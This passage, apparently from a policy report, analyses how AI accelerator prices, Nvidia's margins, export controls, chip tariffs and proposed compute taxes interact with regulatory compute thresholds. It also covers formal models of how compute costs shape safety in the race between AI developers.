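| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | None | In force |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | More than $500 million a year, for the heaviest duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | More than $500 million a year | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

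The EU presumes that a general-purpose model above its threshold poses a systemic risk. The developer must test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. In California, every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP must publish basic information about its new models and report critical safety incidents, but only those with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a safety framework. A start-up that crosses that compute threshold because chips are cheap would therefore have fewer duties than OpenAI.

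None of these laws refers to the price of compute, though two earlier bills did. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered models that used more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 also had a $100 million test, which later amendments replaced with the revenue test.

The result of a cost test depends on whose costs the regulator counts. Suppose Google and Anthropic each train a model with 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on TPU v7 chips at 40% utilisation. The run would cost about $78 million at Google's internal cost of $1.03 per chip-hour, and about $121 million at Anthropic's estimated rental price of $1.60. A law with a $100 million threshold would therefore cover Anthropic's model but not Google's, even though both took the same amount of compute. SB 1047 would have avoided this by using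 average market prices for cloud computing.

Governments can also regulate a model based on what it can do, regardless of its cost. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get licenses before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, as Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recount in *Sovereign by necessity*. The stated concern was cybersecurity. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

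### What does it cost to cross the line?

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at its peak, or 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour at 40% utilisation. Training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP therefore takes about 69 million chip-hours, which cost $139 million at $2 an hour. H100 rental prices have risen in 2026, and each extra 50 cents an hour adds $35 million to the cost.

Newer chips are cheaper for the same work. The table uses the same utilisation and 16-bit arithmetic for each chip. The GB300's hourly rate is Matsuoka's estimate of what the chip costs its owner, and the TPU's is the estimated price that Anthropic pays Google.

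| Chip and hourly rate | Chip-hours for 10²⁶ FLOP | Cost of 10²⁶ FLOP | Cost after a 20% price cut | Cost of 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 at $2.00 | 69 million | $139 million | $111 million | $14 million |
| GB300 at $2.75 | 28 million | $76 million | $61 million | $8 million |
| TPU v7 at $1.60 | 30 million | $48 million | $39 million | $5 million |

These costs cover only the final run. Developers can also use 8-bit arithmetic, which the newer chips process about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, and California's law counts operations of both kinds the same.

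If Nvidia's margin fell to 50% and supply allowed it, buyers would save roughly 20% on compute. Developers using GB300s with between $61 million and $76 million for a final training run could then cross the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. The saving would not affect whether the leading companies cross it. At 40% utilisation, the 100,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs that OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 12 days.

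*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold and 81 above the 10²⁶ threshold at the end of 2028. The 95th percentiles are 306 and 148. The same method gives 23 models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024, close to the 24 that Epoch AI had found, but developers have since disclosed so little that later forecasts are hard to check.

The forecast implies that 84 models will fall between the 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP thresholds. If they are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale and every developer can buy 1.25 times as much compute, about eight of them would move above 10²⁶ FLOP, for a total of 89 instead of 81. This increase is much smaller than the uncertainty in the forecast. It is also smaller than a year's normal growth, since the median number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP rises by almost 50 in 2028.

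Ordinary progress therefore weakens a fixed threshold faster than competition between chip sellers would. If chip performance per dollar keeps improving 1.49-fold a year and the rest of the cost falls in line with it, the $76 million run will cost about $10 million in five years. Regulators will then have to oversee many small developers, raise the threshold, or rely more on revenue and tests of ability. Raising the threshold is risky because better algorithms will let developers reach today's abilities with less compute.

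### Does a dominant seller make chips easier to control?

A rule that Nvidia follows covers most of the market. If regulators wanted chips to report their location, for example, they could achieve much of that goal by having Nvidia alone change its designs.

Nvidia's customers also have strong reasons to accept its conditions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, reports that Nvidia told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. While demand exceeds supply, Nvidia can drop a customer that refuses and sell the chips to the next in the queue. The threat would be weaker if customers could easily buy elsewhere. Even now, Udinmwen points out, a large markup on the chips gives some buyers a reason to take the risk.

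The American government made a similar rule later that month. Chinese companies can't freely buy Nvidia's best chips, but they could rent them abroad. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control agency, said its new rule would stop companies from using remote access to get around limits on shipments.

Under the rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit equals roughly 750 H100s, which would cost about $20 million. At 40% utilization,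 those chips would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. Linked data centers count as one, which makes it harder to stay under the limit by splitting up the work.

This rule and American controls on chip factories apply to every designer's advanced chips. Under an earlier rule, a chip factory or packaging company must presume that an advanced processor is subject to export controls unless an approved designer ordered it or the manufacturer can show otherwise. The November rule gives manufacturers fewer ways to show otherwise. These controls would work about as well if Nvidia had only a fifth of the market, because its rivals would still need TSMC to make their processors and one of three companies to supply their memory.

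Factories can't fully replace sellers as a source of information about chips, though. TSMC knows who ordered a chip but not where it ends up, and the cloud company often knows best who uses it. More competition could make chips harder to track if many new companies sold them to thousands of buyers. Competition from Google and Amazon is less of a problem, since they keep most of their chips in data centers they run.

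A dominant seller also has more to gain from fighting the rules. Huang told lawmakers in December 2026 that Nvidia had left behind a Chinese market worth about $100 billion a year (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). He had opposed the limits for years and negotiated directly with President Trump over them. A smaller chip company would gain less from a weaker rule and have less access to the president.

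Nvidia hasn't always got the rules it wanted. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied countries, the US government stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips. In November 2026 it issued a new rule that rescinded most of the old one but added license requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned customers.

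Nvidia's dominance probably makes rules based on compute easier to enforce, but also harder to pass. Competition would remove only part of the enforcement advantage, because rival chips would still depend on the same factories and memory makers. High accelerator prices are therefore a poor way to control chips.

### Charging for chips sold to China

The United States has also tried to charge for access to its chips. In 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain less powerful chips sold in China. Late that year, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a larger share of the revenue. Cameron reports that Trump first asked for 50%, Huang offered 15%, and they settled on 25%.

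The chips passed through the United States on their way to China so that the government could collect its share as a tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Importers can often reclaim the duty on goods they re-export, but the order that created this tariff rules that out.

Nvidia's margin left a lot of room for bargaining. If a chip sells for $100 and costs $25 to make, Nvidia has $50 of gross profit left after a 25% charge and $25 after a 50% charge. A seller with a 25% gross margin would have had no gross profit left after even the lower charge unless it raised its price. Nvidia may have passed some of the charge on to Chinese buyers, but it could have afforded to pay all of it.

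The Commerce Department approved the sale of nearly 580,000 H200s. They have about the same peak speed as H100s, so together they would have more than twice the computing power that OpenAI used to train Astra. But a US official told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

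Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips in China in the October quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, and the government's 25% would come to $600 million. Nvidia has since stopped these shipments and left them out of its forecast, so the charge now brings in little or nothing. Huang said Nvidia would pay the same rate on Blackwell chips if the government allowed their sale and asked for it.

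Critics say the government shouldn't sell exceptions to a security rule. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said of the earlier 15% deal that export controls "aren't bargaining chips". A charge can raise money for the Treasury, but it doesn't make a chip less useful to a foreign army, and it gives the government a financial reason to approve more sales. A stake in Nvidia, which Trump says he has considered, would create a similar conflict of interest.

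### The American chip tariff

Since 15 January 2026, the United States has had a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips. The order imposing it, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), exempts chips for American data centers, research, start-ups and several other uses. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that importers paid almost none of the tariff on the $143.2 billion of processing units they brought into the country in the first half of 2026.

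The exemption may not last. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was due to give the president a review of the data center chip market by 1 July, but his department had still not published one in late August, according to Stan (2026) in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*. Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* reports that he wants a broad chip tariff with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States. 안 (2026) reports in *반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져* that a separate set of tariffs announced in November, aimed at countries with excess factory capacity, leaves out semiconductors and IT equipment.

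If Nvidia's customers paid a 25% tariff in full, a $100 chip would cost them $125, the same as if Nvidia had raised its gross margin from 75% to 80%. CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) estimates that a 25% tariff on chips and servers would add 15.6% to the cost of building a data center. With frontier compute growing 3.55-fold a year, that increase would delay an American developer by about six weeks.

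CCIA, a technology industry group, also estimates that the tariff would put $180 billion a year of American investment and output at risk. That looks high, because CCIA itself describes a market with a shortage. Nvidia's forecasts imply that customers want about $200 of products for every $170 it can supply. If buyers have fixed budgets, a 15.6% increase in cost would reduce the $200 to $173, still slightly more than Nvidia can make. The tariff would mostly reduce unmet demand, and the world would build about as much compute as before. But some of that compute might move to other countries, and CCIA's estimate runs to 2031, when supply may no longer be the main limit.

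### Could a tax slow AI down?

Some people propose compute taxes to replace the income taxes that governments would lose if AI took many jobs, or to share the profits from AI more widely. Others want the taxes to slow AI down or pay for safety work. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) groups the possible purposes into discouraging harm, redistributing costs and gains, and funding oversight.

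Albrecht's *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* draws on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood to distinguish a tax on the stock of chips and data centers from a tax on their use. Nvidia's margin resembles a tax on the stock of chips that buyers pay once, at purchase. It raises the cost of adding capacity, but unlike a tax on each hour of use, it gives a company no reason to leave a GPU idle once it owns one.

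Like a constant margin, a tax at a constant rate would delay milestones without slowing growth. If it raised the price of compute by 20%, the delay would be less than two months. To slow growth from 3.55-fold to twofold a year, the ratio of the taxed price to the untaxed price would have to rise 1.78-fold every year. If budgets kept growing as before, this would require a tax of about 78% in the first year, 215% in the second and 460% in the third. The tax would have to be even higher during a shortage, because the first 18% or so would only clear the queue.

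Some proposals therefore raise the tax rate with the size of the project. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, argues for taxing larger training runs at higher rates because he thinks the largest ones are the most dangerous. If the rate were proportional to the compute used, a developer would pay a hundred times as much tax on a run ten times as large. But a tax on final training runs would miss the experiments that use most of a developer's research compute.

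*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, addresses that larger total. It proposes a hard cap on the compute each company can use for research and development, a progressive tax below the cap, and a separate limit on individual training runs. If the danger lies beyond a particular scale, a cap works better than a tax, because a company with enough money can pay the tax and keep scaling. Faivre and Cen list this among their reasons against AI taxes. However, a cap requires the government to know how much compute each company uses for research, which is hard to track because the same chips can serve customers an hour later.

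### Would higher prices make AI safer?

Slower progress would leave more time for safety research, but expensive compute would also make that research more expensive. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a model of this trade-off. Competing developers buy compute and divide it between performance, which helps them win the race, and safety, which reduces the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone. If a developer increases both uses of compute *k*-fold, its odds of avoiding a disaster change as follows:

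*odds of safety, relative to before = k^(α − θβ)*

Here *α* is how strongly safety responds to compute used for it, *β* is how strongly performance responds to compute used for it, and *θ* is how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. If developers are identical, a higher compute price makes disaster less likely only if *θ* is greater than *α/β*.

Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5. If *θ* is 1.5, doubling both uses of compute cuts the odds of safety by 16%, so a tax would help. If *θ* is 0.5, doubling them raises the odds by 19%, so a tax would do harm. Nobody has a good measurement of *θ* for frontier AI, so a government can't use the model to decide whether a tax would help. The model also assumes a fixed set of developers, but a large change in price would probably cause some to enter or leave the race.

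Jensen and colleagues note that it would be difficult for a government to tax compute used for performance while exempting compute used for safety, because the same compute can do either. Exempting one careful developer could also increase the risk of disaster. In their model, a large enough subsidy for a single developer makes disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can barely compete and it can concentrate on safety. But helping a developer that is only slightly more careful than the others often makes disaster more likely.

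### A private margin and a public tax

A tax on accelerators could leave buyers paying what they pay now. If competition cut Nvidia's gross margin to 50%, so that a $100 product sold for $50, a $50 tax would bring the price back to $100. At October's sales volume, the Treasury would collect about $58 billion a quarter, and Nvidia could still pay for its research.

Nvidia pays much of its profit to shareholders and invests some of it in AI developers, which can spend it on more compute. The government already gets part of Nvidia's profit through corporate income tax. With a compute tax, it would get much more, and could spend the money on oversight, give it to the public, or use it to subsidise AI.

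A tiny tax would be enough to fund oversight. Faivre and Cen report that Congress set aside up to $10 million in fiscal 2026 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests advanced models. A 0.1% tax on Nvidia's data center sales would raise about $430 million a year at October's sales pace, and it would add too little to the price of compute to noticeably affect training.

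A compute tax would also fall on different companies than Nvidia's margin does. The margin is highest for companies that can't use other chips or credibly threaten to, which are often smaller. A tax could apply to every accelerator at the same rate, or exempt small users altogether. Voters can also change a tax through their representatives, while Nvidia's managers set prices according to what they think is good for the company.

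Nvidia might add a tax on its sales to the existing price instead of cutting its margin to absorb it. If the aim is to raise money without slowing AI, a tax on unusually high profits would do less harm, because Nvidia's most profitable price would be the same with or without it. Such a tax would still reduce the reward for designing the next chip.

Opponents of compute taxes worry most about harm to the rest of the economy. According to PYMNTS, Yale economist Pascual Restrepo told *The Wall Street Journal* that a compute tax would also slow drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection, and could push AI development overseas. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* quotes a Brookings study that compares such a tax to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) argues that governments should help workers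 adapt instead.

ITIF rebuts people who want to protect jobs, but not those who fear a catastrophe. A tax on only very large research budgets would also spare most of the uses Restrepo lists. The risk that development would move abroad is a stronger objection. Both a tariff on chips entering the United States and a tax on American data centers give companies a reason to build elsewhere. Governments could avoid much of this risk by taxing chips where TSMC makes them or where Nvidia sells them, whatever their destination. That would require cooperation from Taiwan or a tax on American companies' worldwide sales, and it would give Chinese chip designers an advantage wherever they could compete.

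## How do accelerator prices affect the race between AI developers?

If every buyer paid less for accelerators, the order of the AI race would probably change little, because the richest developers would buy more compute too. Price differences between developers matter more, and during a shortage, getting chips early can matter most. It is much less certain whether expensive compute makes the race safer. High prices delay all developers by a similar amount, so they give a careful developer little extra time.

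### When everyone pays less

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper compute. More developers can afford a model of a given ability (the access effect), and each developer can train a better model for the same money (the performance effect). The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, so hobbyists could afford it. By then the largest developers had moved on to much harder problems.

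A cut in accelerator prices can improve a smaller developer's model while widening the gap between it and the leader's. Suppose a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can train a model that handles ten-hour tasks. Based on Whitfill and colleagues' estimate, the leader's model could handle tasks of about 28 hours. If Nvidia's margin fell to 50%, both developers could buy 24% more compute, which would raise those figures to 11 and 31 hours. The gap would grow from 18 hours to 20. If its compute grew 3.55-fold a year, the smaller developer would still need 22 months to reach the leader's current amount.

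The access effect is also weaker at the frontier than it first appears. A training run that costs $1.5 billion today would cost about $1.2 billion after the price cut. But if the leaders kept their budgets and trained larger models, a newcomer would still need $1.5 billion to match them.

Pilz and colleagues describe several conditions under which leaders could lose their advantage or keep it:

- **Performance ceilings** help smaller developers catch up. Software has recognised handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better model adds almost nothing.
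- **Thresholds** help leaders. The first developer whose model becomes good enough for a new use may have that market to itself for a while.
- **Direct competition** can make a small lead valuable. A slightly faster trading system can take most of the profit.
- **Early profits** can protect a leader even after rivals match its model, for example if customers have already built its product into their work.

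### Do diminishing returns close the gap?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that developers with little money will eventually come close to the leaders. They use a formula for a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text:

*loss = 1.7 + 1,070 × C^(−0.155)*

*C* is training compute, and 1.7 is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the loss above 1.7, so each one lowers the loss by less than the one before.

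The paper compares a developer that always spends $1,000 with a leader whose spending starts at the same level and grows about 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold a year. The gap in loss between their models widens for a little over three years, then shrinks, even though the leader's advantage in compute keeps growing. With an older formula, in which returns diminish more slowly, the gap peaks after about ten years.

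Under this formula, a price cut for everyone slightly narrows the gap in loss. Models trained with 10²⁷ and 10²⁶ FLOP would have losses of about 1.77 and 1.80. Giving both developers 1.24 times as much compute would shrink the difference by about 3%. The same price cut therefore widens the lead when measured in hours of work but narrows it when measured in loss.

Task length seems the better measure of a developer's advantage, because small differences in reliability compound over a long task. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task 36% of the time, compared with 12% for a model that gets each step right 90% of the time. Gundlach and colleagues also find that the leader's advantage lasts longer on tasks with several steps. They are unsure whether their argument holds for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which frontier developers now use heavily,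 or for contests in which one model tries to beat another.

The paper's real-world evidence is stronger for running models than for training them. On one general-knowledge benchmark, the scores of models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens moved closer to those of the best models available. The data on models of a fixed size, a rough stand-in for training compute, were inconclusive.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026), a later study by several of the same researchers, shows access and performance improving together. The cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell an estimated 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025, while the cost of running the best models rose 3- to 18-fold a year because they were larger and did more reasoning. Models with freely available weights offered the best value at low and medium cost, but closed models had the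 highest scores.

In that study, better algorithms account for about a threefold improvement each year, more than hardware does. A 20% cut in the cost of compute would equal only five to seven weeks of the overall fall in price. Smaller developers therefore have more to gain from learning the leaders' methods than from a discount on GPUs.

### When rivals pay different prices

Custom chips give some developers more compute for the same money. Pilz and colleagues expect these chips to widen the gap between frontier developers and everyone else, because a chip designer's own researchers probably pay less and get the hardware first.

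The table shows what this advantage is worth against a developer that buys Nvidia's GB200, and how much of it would remain if Nvidia's margin fell to 50%. It assumes equal utilisation, 3.55-fold annual growth in compute and constant TPU costs.

| Developer | Compute per dollar now | Equivalent lead | Compute per dollar after the cut | Equivalent lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, using its own TPUs | 1.61 times | 4.5 months | 1.24 times | 2 months |
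| Anthropic, renting TPUs | 1.28 times | 2.4 months | 0.99 times | None |

A general price cut would therefore remove more than half of Google's advantage and all of Anthropic's. Google would probably respond by charging Anthropic less, since, on these figures, Anthropic's rent is about a quarter higher than Google's own cost. Anthropic would then keep some of its advantage, and Google would earn less from renting out accelerators. OpenAI would gain less than other Nvidia customers if, as reported, it already gets a large discount.

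Borrowing costs can matter as much as chip prices. Bonds from CoreWeave and similar neoclouds, and a bond that financed a cluster for Anthropic, yielded close to 15% in October 2026, according to 李 in *SemiAnalysis创始人深度解析*. If a company borrows the full price of equipment that lasts five years, paying 15% interest instead of 6% raises its yearly cost by 26%. By comparison, the yearly cost of compute rises by about 30% if Nvidia earns a 75% margin instead of 50%. A hyperscaler with cheap credit therefore has an advantage over a neocloud even if both pay the same price for GPUs.

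### Who gets the chips?

When Nvidia can't supply everyone, it has to decide which orders to fill first. If two developers have 500,000 GPUs each and Nvidia sells the next 200,000 to one of them, that developer will have 1.4 times as much compute as its rival. Getting GPUs at production cost would give a developer about the same advantage over one that paid full price. The advantage wouldn't be larger because the developer would still have to pay for the rest of the data center.

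Delays have a similar effect. At 3.55-fold annual growth, a developer that waits six months for chips would need 1.9 times as much compute per dollar to make up the lost time, which is more than it would get even if GPUs were free.

During the chip shortage, Nvidia's Jensen Huang told investors in February 2024, "We allocate fairly" (Fortune, 2024). That September, Fortune (2024) described customers who saw each chip they received as a disadvantage for rivals that had missed out. Fortune (2026) reported that limited access to GPUs had also pushed Nvidia's own researchers to make the company's Nemotron models more efficient.

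Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025, Meta for 13%, Amazon and Google for about 9% each, and Oracle for 7% to 8%. It also cites an estimate that Microsoft bought 485,000 of Nvidia's Hopper GPUs (the generation that includes the H100) in 2024, more than twice as many as Meta. These figures don't show whether Nvidia favoured any buyer, because Microsoft may have ordered more. They also don't show which AI developers use the chips, only who owns them.

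Smaller buyers seem to wait longer. In September 2026, some of Nvidia's resellers reported delays of up to a year, according to *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026). One seller said ordinary businesses might wait 8 to 12 months. Some servers were available much sooner because one manufacturer had built them before it had buyers.

The clearest evidence that Nvidia uses allocation as leverage comes from a meeting with neocloud executives in Berlin in October 2026. Huang told them to charge more and get paid upfront, then added, "I could just give all this capacity to Elon! Elon wants it." Dina (2026), in *‘I don’t even need you guys’*, attributes the account to a Wall Street Journal report based on two people who heard the remarks and a third who was briefed on them. The remark was a threat in a sales discussion and doesn't show that Nvidia moved any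 chips to Elon Musk's companies.

Nvidia also has reasons to spread its chips among many customers. Huang told his finance team that summer that big cloud companies' plans to use other chips had left Nvidia with more wafers and memory on order than it needed. If Nvidia relied on a few large customers with chips of their own, it could end up with too few buyers. It has backed smaller cloud companies with more than $170 billion, according to The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds*.

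Nvidia can allocate only what its suppliers make. TSMC decides how to divide its most advanced capacity between Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and other chips, which is why SemiAnalysis calls it a "kingmaker". SemiAnalysis expects AI chips to need 86% of TSMC's N3 output in 2027. Nvidia is also paying suppliers to expand and reserving capacity at nearly every stage of production, according to *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026). A rival with a cheaper chip may therefore be unable to produce enough of it.

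Nvidia's power to choose customers depends on the shortage, which may be easing. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. Nvidia said on 1 December that demand still exceeded supply. Both could be true if customers want the newest systems but not the unsold ones, or if export rules keep servers from reaching the countries where customers want them.

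Those rules can also delay chips that customers have already ordered. In late November, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers while it checked orders against the new American export controls. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reportedly Halts All Server Shipments for Export Compliance Re-Checks* says these reviews usually take eight weeks or longer. That wait would delay a frontier developer by about as much as paying Nvidia a 75% margin instead of 50%.

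### Chinese developers

Chinese developers can't get around export limits just by paying more. Nvidia has stopped its licensed sales to China, and American rules now limit how much compute they can rent abroad.

Cheaper Nvidia chips would help American developers more than Chinese ones. If American developers could buy 24% more compute and Chinese developers got no benefit, the American lead in compute would grow by about two months.

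Chinese developers can buy domestic chips such as Huawei's Ascend, but these generally deliver less compute per dollar. Export controls keep Chinese chip designers from using TSMC's most advanced processes. Epoch AI found no evidence of significant Ascend sales outside China, which suggests that buyers with a choice prefer other chips, though Huawei may have had few left to export. If domestic chips delivered half as much compute per dollar, a Chinese developer with the same budget as an American one would be about seven months behind in compute. If Chinese factories couldn't make enough chips, the developer would fall further behind however much it was willing to spend.

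In 2025, MiniMax was spending about a twentieth as much on research compute as Anthropic, a gap equal to well over two years of growth at 3.55-fold a year. Yet models with freely available weights, many of them Chinese, have trailed the frontier by only a few months to a year. Developers can learn from published research and other companies' models, so the gap between their models can be much smaller than the gap in their compute spending.

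### Does a closer race make developers less careful?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a race to develop a very powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins, so a team can improve its chance of winning by choosing a lower level of safety. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

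Two numbers determine how tempting that is. A larger *μ* means that capability matters more and cutting corners helps less. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the risk is:

*probability of disaster = 1 − μ ÷ (e × n)*

The risk is zero if *μ* is at least *e × n*. The table shows the results for *μ* = 4, including cases where teams know more.

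| What each team knows | Enmity | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 1 | 8% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 1 | 23% | 45% |
| Only its own capability | 0.5 | 5% | 4% |

More teams usually means more risk. The last row is an exception because only weak teams take risks there, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. Knowing more about rivals also increases risk when enmity is high. Today's developers can follow each other's benchmark scores and data center plans, so the third row is probably closest to their situation.

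These percentages aren't forecasts. The model has one race with one prize, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Teams can't buy more compute, join the race late or agree to slow down together. The model doesn't include chip prices, so they can affect its results only by changing the number of teams or the distance between them.

A general price cut probably wouldn't add many frontier teams, because the leaders would keep raising the compute needed to compete. But it could narrow the gap between existing teams by reducing the advantage of custom chips. In a model where teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to 1. If enmity is 1 and the lead shrinks from 0.3 to 0.2, the risk of disaster rises from 70% to 80%.

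In Jensen and colleagues' model, in which developers do buy compute, the effect of a discount depends on how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. They tested a case where one developer pays half as much as its rival, roughly the difference between Google's cost and that of a GB300 buyer. If safety becomes only slightly harder to achieve, giving the discount to the stronger developer can push the weaker one to cut corners on safety. If it becomes much harder, it is safer to give the discount to the stronger developer, because a larger lead takes some of the pressure off it. When the trade-off between performance and safety is steepest, giving neither developer a discount is safest.

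Giving cheap compute to the developer that worries most about disaster may not help. In some versions of the model, the discount does more good if its less worried rival gets it, because the cautious developer won't skimp as much on safety to keep up. These results come from computer calculations for selected values, not general proofs, so Nvidia or a government can't use them to decide which company to favour. But they do show that a supplier with market power could affect safety without meaning to.

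### Does expensive compute buy time?

High prices could give researchers more time to make AI safe. The companies that spend most on compute will usually discover dangerous abilities first, so they have time to test their models and prepare defences before others catch up. In *Meek Models*, Gundlach and colleagues call this period a "governance window". For example, Pilz and colleagues say developers could use an advanced model to find software vulnerabilities before attackers with weaker models do.

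High prices don't necessarily make that period longer. If a developer always spends one hundredth of what a leader spent on a model, and hardware and algorithms improve at the rates in *Meek Models*, it could train an equally good model about 3.4 years later. If the price of compute doubled for both companies, both would train their models later, but the interval would still be about 3.4 years.

Expensive compute delays both developers, which gives governments and outside researchers more time before the leader's model arrives. But at recent growth rates, a 75% margin on accelerators adds at most two or three months of delay compared with a 50% margin, and it makes safety experiments more expensive. Developers might not use the extra time well. When several prominent industry figures called for slower AI development in September 2026, Martin found that analysts had seen no effect on hardware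 demand.

The same window lets a small group gain power. While only a few companies have the best models, they can earn large profits, attract the strongest researchers and become hard to replace. Gundlach and colleagues call the window a double-edged sword for this reason. Nvidia's general price level probably adds little to this concentration, since the largest developers would still outspend the rest if prices were halved. Special discounts and early access are more concerning because they lengthen the lead of whichever company gets them. Whether a longer lead makes the world safer depends on how the company uses it.

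### What if prices fell suddenly?

Another worry is that high prices only delay scaling. If prices suddenly fell, developers might be able to train much larger models before anyone had prepared for them. The table compares three such price drops, again assuming 3.55-fold growth.

| Change | Compute for the same money | Equivalent growth |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's margin falls to 50% | 1.24 times | 2 months |
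| Nvidia's margin falls to zero | 1.41 times | 3.3 months |
| GB300 rents fall from $2.75 an hour to the $0.40 it costs to run the chip | 6.9 times | 18 months |

The first two increases would arrive gradually, because a lower price affects only new chips. If the world's computing capacity is growing 2.6-fold a year and suppliers could make 24% more chips from the day of the price cut, total capacity would be only 5% higher than otherwise after three months and 15% higher after a year. In a shortage, suppliers couldn't make the extra chips, so the increase would be smaller or come later.

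A collapse in rental prices could have a much faster effect, because the machines would already be running. It would most likely happen after many customers had stopped using their capacity. Rental prices have fallen recently, but not nearly that much.

Developers competing for those machines would bid the price back up, but OpenAI might not need to rent many. It trained GPT-6 Astra on roughly 15% of its capacity, so it could already attempt a run almost seven times as large by pausing its other work. If demand fell, it would turn away fewer customers by doing so.

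A ban on large training runs could lead to a bigger jump in training compute once it ended than high prices would. During a ban, factories could keep making chips for other uses, and developers could use those chips for training when it ended. High prices leave fewer chips available for training later, unless suppliers are already making as many as they can.

A sevenfold jump would let a developer skip the intermediate models in which it might have noticed a dangerous ability. The developer could still get some warning by pausing the run at several points to test the unfinished model, but a company trying to use cheap machines before rents rose again would have a strong reason not to wait.
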